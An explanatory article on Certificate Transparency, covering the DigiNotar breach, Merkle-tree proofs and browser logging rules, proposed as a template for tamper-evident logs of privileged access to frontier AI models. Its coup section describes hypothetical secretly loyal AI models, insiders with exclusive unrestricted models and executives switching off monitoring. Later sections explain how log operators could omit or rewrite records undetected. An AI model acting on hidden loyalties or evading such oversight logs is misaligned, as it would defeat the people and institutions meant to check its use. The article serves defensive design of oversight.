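# Certificate Transparency as a model for publicly verifiable logs of access to frontier AI models

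## Why certificates are publicly logged, and why AI access might be

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Anyone can read the logs and check that their operators have not altered or removed earlier records, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, proposed the system in November 2011, less than three months after news broke that an intruder had used a Dutch company's servers to forge certificates for Google and dozens of other names. The same kind of log could record anything that outsiders have reason to check, such as the use of powerful AI models by the few people who can run them before release or without their safeguards.

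### Certificates and the authorities behind them

A web certificate identifies whose computer is at the other end of a connection, which encryption alone does not do. It is a short signed file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a cryptographic key belonging to the domain's owner. Certificate authorities, many of them companies, issue these files and must first check that the applicant controls the domain. In one method that Google (2023) describes, the authority picks a random value, asks the applicant to place it on the website and then looks for it there.

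Each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. The browser checks in the background whether a chain of signatures links a site's certificate to an authority on the list, and accepts the certificate if it does.

The weakness is that any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website, whether or not the site's owner has ever dealt with it. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2014) put the number of such authorities at several hundred. Suppose a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority. An attacker who breaks into a careless one, or bribes someone there, can make a second certificate for the bank's domain. The attacker must then intercept traffic between the bank and its customers, which an internet provider or a government can do by redirecting it to its own machine. The customer's browser opens the connection as usual because the forged certificate has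 a valid signature from a listed authority. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack. The bank may never find out, because only the victims receive the forged certificate.

### DigiNotar, summer 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in there, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs it almost day by day. The intruder entered the company's outer web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July. Attempts to forge a certificate began on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. DigiNotar found out on 19 July, when an automatic test that its staff had repaired turned up certificates that matched nothing in the company's administrative records. DigiNotar revoked the forgeries it could find,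 hired a security firm and by the end of the month believed that it had contained the problem. It did not notify Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, although some of the forgeries were for Mozilla's add-ons site.

The clean-up had missed one forged certificate, valid for addresses under google.com. On 4 August someone began to use it in Iran on a large scale. Browsers can check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server received such queries about this one from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them Iranian. That count only roughly indicates the number of victims, since several people may share one address and one person may use several. The attack came to light on 28 August because a Gmail user in Iran posted a browser warning on a Google support forum. He was using Chrome, which had an extra built-in check for Google's certificates.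 A forged certificate for a site without such a check would have raised no warning.

DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August. On the same day, Google announced that Chrome would disable the authority during investigations (*An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks*, 2011). On 3 September, when the Dutch government withdrew its own trust, Google rejected every authority that DigiNotar operated. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The removal also disrupted Dutch government services that relied on DigiNotar's certificates. Laurie lists buying and selling cars and clearing customs electronically among the things that stopped working.

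Mozilla had permanently removed DigiNotar in the same week. Johnathan Nightingale, then its director of Firefox engineering, gave three reasons in Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011): DigiNotar had stayed silent for six weeks, real users had been attacked, and nobody knew the extent of the breach. "The integrity of the SSL system cannot be maintained in secrecy," he wrote, using an older name for web encryption. By then, DigiNotar had confirmed more than 200 forged certificates. Fox-IT later identified 531 and said the list was incomplete.

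It had to be incomplete because DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. A suspicious entry was therefore only weak evidence that something had happened, and investigators could infer nothing from the absence of one. When an organisation holds the only copy of its records, an intruder or the organisation itself can alter or delete them without outsiders being able to tell.

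### A log that outsiders can check

One possible fix was to extend Chrome's extra check, known as pinning, to every site. The owner would declare which certificates are correct, and the browser would reject the rest. Langley dismissed this as a long-term answer in *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on his blog, ImperialViolet. Laurie later explained that an owner who loses a key is locked out of the site until the declaration expires, so a declaration short enough to avoid a long outage gives little protection.

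*Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) instead proposed a public list of certificates, intended to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. The proposal left the authorities and their powers unchanged.

Certificate Transparency relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any practical length into a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, the function in the original specification, gives 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Someone who holds a file's hash can therefore later recognise the exact file. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, which stays secret. Anyone with the matching public key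 can then check who signed the text and that it has not changed since. The signer cannot easily deny having signed it, so if a log operator signs two incompatible versions of its log, the signed versions are evidence against the operator.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) turned the proposal into a technical specification, which has since been replaced by a newer version. The easiest way to understand the roles in the system is to follow one certificate.

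The submitter, usually the certificate authority, sends the certificate to a log. The log operator stores it and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed promise to include the certificate in the log within a set time. That time is usually 24 hours, according to the project's guide, Certificate Transparency. The operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, which lets it prove to outsiders that an entry is present and that no earlier entry has changed. When a user visits the site, the browser receives the certificate and the timestamp. The browser is the relying party, meaning the party that decides whether to accept what was logged, and it can reject the certificate. Monitors read the entries and look for illegitimate certificates. A company can run a monitor for its own domains or subscribe to someone else's. Auditors check the log's proofs and signatures,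 regardless of what the entries contain.

If a certificate authority keeps a forged certificate out of the logs, browsers now reject it. If the authority logs it, the domain's owner can see it and have it revoked. The authority could also conspire with a log operator, who falsely promises to log the certificate. Laurie and Langley conceded that this would fool some users for a time. But once people compare what the log has shown to different parties, the false promise proves the operator's misconduct, and browsers can stop trusting that log. Under these rules, the forged Google certificate would either have failed in Iranian browsers or have appeared in a public log before the mass interception began on 4 August.

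The log does not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but it gives the domain owner a chance to find out. Laurie and colleagues are explicit that a timestamp from the log does not make a certificate legitimate, since the owner may not have checked the log or the authority may refuse to revoke the certificate. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* presents the system as a response to the 2011 attacks on DigiNotar and other authorities, and to how little outsiders could see of the way authorities worked.

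### Privileged access to AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models are in a comparable position, because they can use those models in ways that nobody outside observes. Privileged access is use of a model beyond what ordinary customers get. It covers the use of unreleased models, versions without safeguards, staff tools, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which allow anyone who holds them to run it on other hardware).

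For example, an employee whose job is to test a "helpful-only" model, which has few of the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests, might ask it how to break into a former employer's network. AI company staff had access to such models by April 2025, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. A chief executive might work for months with a model that the public has not seen, and have the monitoring of those sessions switched off on the ground that it slows the work or creates legal risk. A government official might have sole use of a model that no legislature, court or rival agency can try.

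Restricted release of AI models is now routine. In April 2026 Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the AI company Anthropic was giving a group of technology and security firms a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had not released the model because of concern about cyberattacks, since attackers can also use it to find security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June roughly 50 initial partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Outsiders know about this arrangement because Anthropic chose to announce it, but its announcements do not include what each user asked the model to do.

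Governments have begun to claim early access to frontier models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank, describes a US executive order of June 2026 that provides for the US government to preview certain models before anyone else, on a voluntary basis. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI does not consider government access new or necessarily improper, but it objects to criteria that outsiders cannot see. The European Union's AI Office may demand access too, but under a published law. A government can also cut off other people's access suddenly. Ten days after the order, the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, and to comply, the company suspended access for every customer.

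### The argument about coups

The most serious reason to monitor this kind of access is that it could help a few people seize a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that the reluctance of these people is a check on power. AI systems that can do their work would remove that check.

The report describes several ways this could happen. Leaders might openly replace their staff with AI that obeys them alone. Someone inside a developer might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the successors it helps build, and eventually to military systems. Or a few insiders might keep exclusive access to a model with superhuman ability in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. An access log is most relevant to this last case. It is also somewhat relevant to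 secret loyalties, because planting one requires using the developer's internal models and tools.

Forethought recommends that developers log internal use and later review the logs for patterns, taking into account each user's role and duties. A single session may look innocent because finding a vulnerability is the first step both in patching it and in exploiting it. Models without safeguards should be reachable only through interfaces that record their use, or only with the permission of several people. Their security should hold even against the most senior executives, whom Forethought regards as the greatest insider threat. In high-stakes settings such as AI research and the military, trusted outsiders should receive information about who uses AI, for what and with how much computing power. The public should receive a redacted version, and independent auditors should have enough access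 to confirm that the information is accurate. A public, append-only log is one way to implement these recommendations.

A sceptic could doubt parts of this argument, because it rests on scenarios and assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power. Forethought acknowledges wide disagreement about whether and when such systems will exist, and judged the models of April 2025 too weak to help a coup significantly. Mythos found thousands of flaws a year later, which makes the part about hacking less hypothetical, but finding flaws is still far from controlling an army. The scenarios involving loyal AI also require governments and militaries to install these systems widely, which they may do slowly. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties may also improve as fast as methods for planting them.

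Another doubt is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to abolish the safeguards first. Forethought grants this but replies that other powerful parties would resist the removal of some safeguards, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The reply is reasonable, but a log is of little use here if the person at the top can quietly switch it off. Coups are therefore the hardest test for a log, since the suspect may run the company that keeps it. Access would be worth recording even without the risk of a coup, because an employee could turn an unrestricted model on a former employer.

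### A sample entry

In the AI version of the system, a developer would submit an entry to a log each time someone made privileged use of a model. With invented values, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 21:40 UTC |
| Person or role | Staff member 0417, security testing |
| Model | Unreleased model A, version without safeguards |
| Reason | Test of the model's ability to write attack code |
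| Hash of the content | 7c1e…b09d (32 bytes in full) |

The conversation stays with the developer, and only its hash goes into the log. Readers cannot recover the text from the hash, provided that the developer mixes in random data before hashing to prevent guessing. An investigator who later obtains the conversation and the random data can recompute the hash and compare it with the logged one. The two would differ if even one word had been changed.

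An access log could have the same structure as a certificate log, with the same tree of hashes holding either kind of entry, but the two would differ in three ways. A forged certificate is useless until someone else's browser accepts it, but a developer can run a model on its own machines without anyone's acceptance. A certificate names a domain, whose owner has a reason to look for it, while staff member 0417's entry does not name anyone the access might harm. Finally, a certificate log holds the certificate itself, while an access entry is only someone's statement about what happened. Certificate Transparency lets outsiders establish that a record exists, that nobody has changed it since, that everyone sees the same list, and that a certificate missing from the list will not work. Which of these guarantees would still hold if the entries described the use of a model?

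## How a hash tree proves that a record is present and unaltered

The Merkle tree, a binary tree of hashes, provides two of these guarantees: that a record exists and that nobody has changed it since. The bottom row contains a hash of each entry. Each hash higher up combines two hashes below it, so the single hash at the top, the root, depends on every entry in the log. The root is always 32 bytes long, regardless of the log's size. After publishing the root, the log operator can prove facts about the log to anyone who has a copy of it.

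Ralph Merkle introduced hash trees in his 1979 doctoral thesis, and their early uses mostly involved data that did not change. Crosby and Wallach adapted them in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) to a log that keeps growing and whose operator may be dishonest. Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree, with a different rule for trees that are not full.

### Building the tree

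The following seven invented entries could come from an AI developer's access log for 14 September 2026. They are numbered from 0, and entry 3 is staff member 0417's session from the earlier sample.

| Index | Leaf hash | Time | Person | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 09:05 | Staff member 0102 | Unreleased model A |
| 1 | b | 11:30 | Staff member 0388 | Weights of model A, copied to another server |
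| 2 | c | 16:15 | Staff member 0102 | Unreleased model A |
| 3 | d | 21:40 | Staff member 0417 | Model A, version without safeguards |
| 4 | e | 21:55 | Staff member 0231 | Unreleased model A |
| 5 | f | 22:20 | Staff member 0417 | Model A, version without safeguards |
| 6 | j | 23:10 | Staff member 0388 | Unreleased model A |

The letters follow an example in the 2013 specification by Laurie, Langley and Kasper, which is why the last one is j. Two formulas produce all the hashes:

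```
leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

The symbol || means that strings of bytes are joined end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. To decide which hashes to combine, the operator splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, then splits each part the same way until only single entries remain. For example, seven entries split into four and three, the four into two and two, and the three into two and one.

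```
                root
             /        \
          k              l
        /   \          /   \
      g       h       i     j
     / \     / \     / \    |
    a   b   c   d   e   f   |
    |   |   |   |   |   |   |
    0   1   2   3   4   5   6
```

The hash g is SHA-256(0x01 || a || b), k is SHA-256(0x01 || g || h), and the root is SHA-256(0x01 || k || l). Entry 6 has no entry to pair with yet, so its leaf hash j is paired one level higher than the other leaf hashes.

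With this way of splitting, the hash of a full subtree never changes. When an eighth entry arrives, it pairs with entry 6, which changes l and the root but leaves g, h, i and k as they were. The length of the list determines the shape of the tree. Two people with the same entries in the same order therefore always compute the same root, and an auditor who knows only the length can work out where each hash belongs.

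The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from pairs of hashes. Without them, k would be SHA-256(g || h), which would also be the leaf hash of a 64-byte entry consisting of g followed by h. A log with two entries, g || h and i || j, would then have the same root as the log of seven, and a dishonest operator could produce a valid proof that the log contained an entry nobody had submitted. The fake entry would look like random data, so readers would easily spot it among certificates but might miss it in an access log whose entries consisted mostly of hashes. The extra byte prevents this because the same 64 bytes have different hashes as an entry and as a pair.

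### Proving that an entry is present

Suppose an auditor has the root, knows that the log has seven entries, and has received a copy of entry 3 from the developer. To prove that this entry is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes, c, g and l. The auditor then computes:

```
d    = SHA-256(0x00 || entry 3)
h    = SHA-256(0x01 || c || d)
k    = SHA-256(0x01 || g || h)
root = SHA-256(0x01 || k || l)
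```

If the result equals the published root, entry 3 is in the log at that position. The binary digits of the index, read from right to left, determine the side on which each supplied hash goes. A 1 puts the hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right. The index 3 is 011 in binary, so c and g go on the left and l goes on the right. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the newer specification, gives the full procedure, including an adjustment for entries near the uneven right edge of the tree.

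If entry 3 were not in the tree, an operator could still send any three hashes as a fake proof, but the calculation would reach the published root only if two different inputs gave the same hash at some step. Nobody knows how to find two such inputs for SHA-256.

The auditor does not see the other six entries, which is useful if some of them are confidential. The proof can also cover the conversation behind an entry, because the sample entry contained a hash of the conversation combined with random data. An investigator who obtains the conversation and the random data can recompute that hash, compare it with the one in the entry, and recompute the hashes from the entry up to the root. If the operator has published the root, nobody at the company can later change the conversation without causing this check to fail.

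Inclusion proofs stay small because they need roughly one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. A log of a billion entries has about 30 levels, since 2 to the power of 30 is slightly more than a billion, so a proof takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 960 bytes. The blog post *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the general rule as lg N hashes for N entries, where lg is the logarithm to base 2.

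An auditor can also use an inclusion proof to check whether the operator has kept the promise in a signed certificate timestamp. The operator must be able to supply the proof once the promised time has passed.

### Proving that nothing earlier has changed

An inclusion proof covers one entry in one version of the log, so an operator could leave entry 3 alone and rewrite entry 1. To rule that out, an auditor needs a consistency proof, which shows that a later tree contains the earlier one unchanged.

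Suppose the auditor saved the root at 17:00, when the log had three entries. The tree then consisted of g, which covers entries 0 and 1, and c, which covers entry 2. By midnight the log has seven entries, and the operator sends the hashes c, d, g and l. The auditor uses them to compute both roots:

```
old root = SHA-256(0x01 || g || c)

h        = SHA-256(0x01 || c || d)
k        = SHA-256(0x01 || g || h)
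new root = SHA-256(0x01 || k || l)
```

The first result must equal the root saved at 17:00, and the last must equal the current root. Both calculations use g and c, so the first three entries must be the same in both trees. The hashes d and l cover the entries the operator has added since. The auditor doesn't need any of the entries for this check. Some proofs are shorter. When a log grows from four entries to seven, l alone is enough, because the old root was k. A consistency proof for a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For a billion entries, that is at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

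Now suppose that at 23:30 the operator rewrites entry 1, so that the copying of model weights becomes an ordinary session. This changes b, and with it g, k and the root. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, a change to any record cascades up through every level. The operator publishes the new root as the root of the seven-entry log. When the auditor asks for a consistency proof from 17:00, the operator has two options, and both fail:

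- With the original g, the auditor's first calculation gives the saved root, but the second gives the root of the unaltered log, which differs from the one the operator has just published.
- With the altered g, the second calculation matches the published root, but the first no longer gives the root from 17:00.

Someone who kept a copy of the original entry 1 would also notice the change, because no inclusion proof for it leads to the new root. But an inclusion proof for entry 3 would still succeed, since the operator can send the altered g along with c and l. A newcomer who arrives at midnight without an earlier root would find nothing wrong with the seven-entry log. The operator can therefore rewrite an entry undetected unless someone outside kept an earlier root, the original entry or a signed receipt for it.

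Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, ran a small version of this test on PunkGo, a program that uses a tree of the same design to log what AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as editing files or running code) do on a personal computer. Zhang logged five actions, then changed the third directly in the database. The altered record no longer matched its leaf hash, and the inclusion proof against the original root failed.

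### What the operator's signature adds

The log's operator signs the root so that an auditor can verify where it came from. A signed tree head contains the number of entries, the root hash and the time, with one signature over all three. The operator doesn't need to sign the proofs, because the auditor uses them to recompute a root that is already signed.

The signature also makes a tree head usable as evidence. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that if an operator has signed two incompatible roots, its only excuse is that someone else took control of the log's server or key.

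Signing the number of entries stops the operator from quietly dropping the newest ones. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for AI agents that work across organisations, reports a test of a log without this protection. The log's checks caught every kind of change to an entry but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. In a transparency log, an auditor with a signed tree head for seven entries can refute an operator who later claims there were only five.

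The time in the tree head shows whether the log is current. The operator must be able to supply a tree head no older than the maximum time the log allows for adding a new entry. If nothing has arrived, the operator signs the same root again with a new time. If an access log received nothing for a day, its operator would therefore have signed a statement saying so, which could embarrass a developer if evidence of unlogged use came out later. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling also limit how often an operator may sign new tree heads, because an operator who signed a new one for every query could use it to track whoever made the query.

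A signature does not by itself link one tree head to the next, so an auditor who verifies only signatures would accept the altered log from 23:30. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), which applies these structures to messages between AI agents, defines a signed checkpoint as a commitment to one snapshot of the log and treats continuity between snapshots as a separate check.

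### Hash chains

A simpler design is the hash chain, in which each new hash covers the previous hash and the new entry:

```
new hash = H(previous hash || new entry)
```

The newest hash in a chain depends on every entry before it, just as the root of a tree does, but a chain requires an auditor to receive much more data. To prove that an old entry lies under the newest hash, the operator must send data for every later entry. For a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach estimated that this would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. A proof from their tree needed about 3 KB, which is more than the 960 bytes above partly because their proofs also cover the path to the newest entry. Checking that one version of a chain continues another is also slow, since the auditor must go through every entry added in between.

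Adding an entry is faster in a chain, where it takes one hash however long the log is, than in a tree, where the work grows with the number of levels. Crosby and Wallach consider this advantage fleeting because "tamper-evidence requires auditing." An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular tree head can tamper with the entries under it, so the work of maintaining a log has to include the work of auditing it.

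For a small log of privileged access, the difference in size may not matter much. At a thousand entries a day, a year of hashes comes to about 12 MB, which any auditor could download. The tree is more useful if the log also covers automated use, or if many outsiders each want to check a few entries.

A hash chain can also leave its newest entry unprotected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a log for AI agents that take thousands of actions over hours or days. They edited and deleted events at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000. With only a hash chain, their checks caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the last event because no later event contained its hash. When the researchers also grouped the events into Merkle trees of 100, the checks caught the changes at all ten positions. Publishing every new hash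 in the chain would also have closed this gap, so publishing the latest hash may matter more than the choice between a chain and a tree. Neither version detected a second, forked history until the researchers also published their hashes outside the log, on a public blockchain.

### The exact guarantee

Someone with a genuine tree head can verify that a given entry is at a given position in the list that the tree head covers. They can also verify that this list begins with all the entries covered by an earlier tree head, in the same order.

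Cryptographers have proved this formally for Certificate Transparency, on the assumption that the operator is trying to cheat. They established three limits on a dishonest operator and one on a dishonest monitor:

- An operator cannot present two different lists of entries under the same tree head.
- An operator cannot present a list together with a valid inclusion proof, under the same tree head, for an entry missing from that list.
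- An operator cannot connect two tree heads with a valid consistency proof unless the older list is the beginning of the newer one.
- A monitor cannot make an honest operator appear to have broken a promise to include an entry.

"Cannot" here means that anyone who managed it would also have found two different inputs with the same hash or, in the case of the monitor, might instead have forged the operator's signature. The proof of the first property compares, from the top down, the trees of two different lists that supposedly have the same root. At each node compared, the two hashes are equal. If their inputs are also equal, so are the hashes one level down, and the comparison continues there. Since the lists differ somewhere, it must eventually reach two different inputs with the same hash. This holds even if one tree has an entry where the other has a pair of hashes, because the input for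 an entry starts with the byte 0x00 and the input for a pair starts with 0x01.

The guarantee therefore depends on the hash function, which can become insecure over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers could produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* predicts that SHA-256 will eventually be broken too. This is a bigger concern for access records than for certificates, which expire, because a court or a historian might want to know decades later who used a model. The newer specification lets each log choose its hash function from an approved list, so an operator could copy an old log into a new tree with a stronger function before the old function is broken.

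The auditor also needs a genuine tree head, and can recognise one only with the log's real public key. An attacker can invent a log, sign its root with a new key and supply valid proofs for it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system for logging AI decisions that guards against this by refusing to trust any key that arrives with the signature, so the auditor must obtain the key separately. On the web, browser makers could include the keys of accepted logs in the browser. An access log for AI would need someone equally independent of the developer to distribute its key.

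### The same tree with AI records

These calculations do not depend on what an entry contains. The formal proofs apply to any string of bits, so they hold for records of model use as well as for certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling say the design could log any binary data, as long as the log has some rule for what it accepts.

Certificate logs accept only certificates with a chain of signatures leading to a recognised authority. This keeps out junk and identifies who is responsible for each entry. An access log would need a different rule, such as accepting only entries signed with a registered developer's key, but the tree, the tree heads and both kinds of proof would stay the same.

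Engineers have built several logs of this kind for AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) packages the record of a whole agent session, signs it and adds it to the customer's own Merkle log. The paper calls its signing methods established prior art and claims only their combination as new. PunkGo follows the 2013 specification. Zhang checked it with separate verification code and found that all ten inclusion proofs for a ten-entry log were valid, as was the consistency proof after five more entries were added. Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI records the decisions of a filter that allows or blocks requests to an AI model, and later groups those records into signed Merkle trees.

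The measured delays are small:

| Source | Work per record | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Record an agent's action in the chain and the current batch | about 0.05 milliseconds |
| Beshane | Record and sign a decision without waiting for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds |
| Zhang | Check an action, store it and update the tree | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds |
| Beshane | Record and sign a decision after the disk confirms storage | 16 milliseconds |

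The systems ran on different machines and did different work, so the table is not a ranking. A single model call usually takes seconds, according to *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, so even 16 milliseconds is hard to notice. In Beshane's measurements, nearly all the delay came from waiting for the disk. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds in total, and checking one inclusion proof took about 4 millionths of a second.

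A system can avoid the wait by answering first and storing the record afterwards, but a crash in between would then erase the record of an action it has already allowed. Beshane's receipts therefore show whether the record had reached the disk. An access log for privileged use should store the record before answering, because a 16-millisecond delay matters little to an employee opening a model without safeguards, and the record of that session may be the one someone most wants to erase.

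Waiting limits how many records a log can take. Beshane's system handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting and about 240 with it. PunkGo managed roughly 400 actions a second, but its proofs took longer to produce as the log grew, reaching 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries. Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000. The proofs were slow because of a shortcut in the program, which loads every hash in the log to produce a proof of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Either system could record what people at an AI company do by hand, but logging every action of large numbers of automated agents would need a faster design.

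### What the tree never promised

A hash tree cannot show whether its entries are true. PunkGo records what an agent reports having done, so a false report also gets a valid proof. Crosby and Wallach trust whoever submits an entry to submit it correctly, and promise only that nobody can hide or change it unnoticed afterwards. In an access log, the developer would be that trusted party.

A hash tree does not guarantee that anyone reads the entries or that everyone sees the same log. An operator can keep two trees, show each to a different audience and supply valid proofs for both. The deception can go undetected until someone compares the tree heads.

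The tree does not guarantee that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder cannot capture actions that bypass it. In one of Zhang's tests, PunkGo rejected five out-of-bounds actions and, by design, did not log them. An access log would need to record such attempts, because a failed attempt to open a restricted model may be the first sign of trouble.

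*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and hashes cannot reveal an action that was left out of the log. Leaving it out changes neither the submitted entries nor the signed checkpoint over them, so every check still succeeds. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in records of AI agents. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agents flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

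*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a way to record what groups of AI agents do. Independent recorders number every event at points that an agent must pass through to act, such as a call to a model. If a record later goes missing, it leaves a visible gap in the numbers. This works only for the channels that the recorders watch. If an employee copied the weights to another machine and ran the model there, the numbers would show no gap.

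## How browsers force certificates into the logs

A hash tree protects the entries it contains but doesn't give anyone a reason to submit them. On the web, browsers provide that reason. A certificate authority can still issue an unlogged certificate, but visitors using Chrome, Safari or Firefox will see a warning instead of the website.

### From request to page load

Suppose the owner of example.com has asked for a certificate, and the authority has checked that the owner controls the domain. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* explains that most web servers cannot send the log's timestamps separately from the certificate, so the best place for them is inside it. But the authority's signature covers everything in the certificate, so the authority needs the timestamps before it signs, and a log cannot timestamp a certificate that does not exist yet.

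The 2013 specification by Laurie and colleagues solves this with a precertificate. It has the same contents as the planned certificate, plus a marker known as the poison extension, which makes ordinary software reject it. The process then has six steps:

1. The authority fills in the domain, the key and the dates, adds the poison extension and signs the result.
2. It sends this precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates that leads to a recognised authority.
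3. Each log checks the chain and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. The timestamp covers the contents without the poison extension, so it will also fit the final certificate.
4. The authority removes the poison extension, inserts the timestamps and signs the final certificate.
5. The owner installs the certificate on the web server.
6. A visitor's browser receives the certificate and checks its chain of signatures. It then checks each timestamp, using a list of accepted logs and their public keys that the browser's maker supplies.

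The browser never contacts a log during this process. It needs only the certificate and its own list.

Websites cannot use a precertificate, but Laurie and colleagues treat the signature on it as a binding statement of intent to issue the final certificate. Wrongly issuing a precertificate therefore counts as wrongly issuing the certificate. Without that rule, an authority caught wrongly issuing a precertificate could say that it had never made the final certificate, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

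### A promise to log

A timestamp contains no hashes from the tree and is only a promise to add the certificate to the log within a set period, the maximum merge delay. This delay is usually 24 hours, so even if the log's operator is honest, a forged certificate could work in every browser for a day before any monitor could find it. If the operator breaks the promise, the entry may never appear, and someone has to detect the omission afterwards.

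Browsers accept a signature from the log instead of requiring an inclusion proof. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) gives two reasons. A log takes in billions of certificates over its lifetime, and it may need time to make a new entry available during an incident or under heavy load. And if browsers asked the log for proofs themselves, its operator would learn which sites people visit. A signature avoids both problems because the log produces it at once and it travels with the certificate. Laurie and colleagues add that checking the log later means the user doesn't have to wait on a slow network or a firewall.

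Newer logs have nearly closed the gap. Since 2025 Chrome has also accepted logs that publish their trees as static files, and *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set their maximum merge delay at one minute. A timestamp from such a log includes the entry's position, so the operator must choose the position before signing. The timestamp still doesn't prove that the entry has been published. In the same discussion, the engineer Matthew McPherrin pointed out that a log could assign a position, return the timestamp and publish the new part of the tree later.

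An access log for AI could avoid the compromise if it recorded only about a thousand sessions a day. Its operator could add each entry to the tree and return an inclusion proof before the model started, without exposing anyone's browsing history.

### The rules in each browser

Chrome's requirement depends on how long the certificate is valid:

| Certificate lifetime | Timestamps required, each from a different log |
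|---|---|
| Up to 180 days | 2 |
| More than 180 days | 3 |

At least two of the timestamps must come from logs with different operators, so one dishonest operator cannot get an unlogged certificate accepted. At least one must come from a log that Chrome still accepts when it makes the check. The others may come from logs that Google has since retired, if they were issued before the retirement. Without this exception, retiring a log would break every site that had used it. If the web server sends the timestamps separately from the certificate, Chrome requires two from currently accepted logs with different operators, whatever the certificate's lifetime.

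Chrome stops enforcing these requirements if its list of logs is more than 70 days old. Google publishes a new list every day, but some devices do not receive updates. If Chrome kept enforcing the requirements with an old list, it would reject valid certificates whose timestamps came from a newer log. Seventy days after a log is added to the list, every copy of Chrome either recognises the log or has stopped checking, so certificate authorities know they can safely start to use it. However, a copy of Chrome that has not been updated for more than 70 days accepts unlogged certificates.

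The cut-off also delays changes to the rules. Chrome at first required at least one timestamp from an older type of log, in case the new static logs failed. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* to drop this requirement and estimated that certificate authorities could not rely on the change in every copy of Chrome before mid-March 2026. The current policy no longer includes the requirement.

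Under Chrome's logging policy, certificates with too few timestamps "will simply fail to validate", but the policy does not treat them as mis-issued. The browser therefore counts valid timestamps, which it can do instantly on the user's device, without having to determine whether a certificate is forged or whether anyone acted in bad faith.

Mozilla requires the same numbers of timestamps for Firefox, two for certificates valid for up to 180 days and three for longer ones. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) explains that Firefox recognises the logs on Chrome's list, although Mozilla can disqualify any of them. Google gave permission for this use of its list. Apple's Safari also requires at least two logs, according to Cloudflare. *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* (Tong, 2026) noted that Firefox also has the 70-day cut-off, but found no equivalent in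 Apple's published policy.

### A second rule, for the authorities

According to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, Google first imposed the requirement in 2015 on extended-validation certificates, for which the issuer also verifies the legal identity of the organisation behind a site. Google extended the requirement to the other types of public certificate in April 2018, and Firefox followed later.

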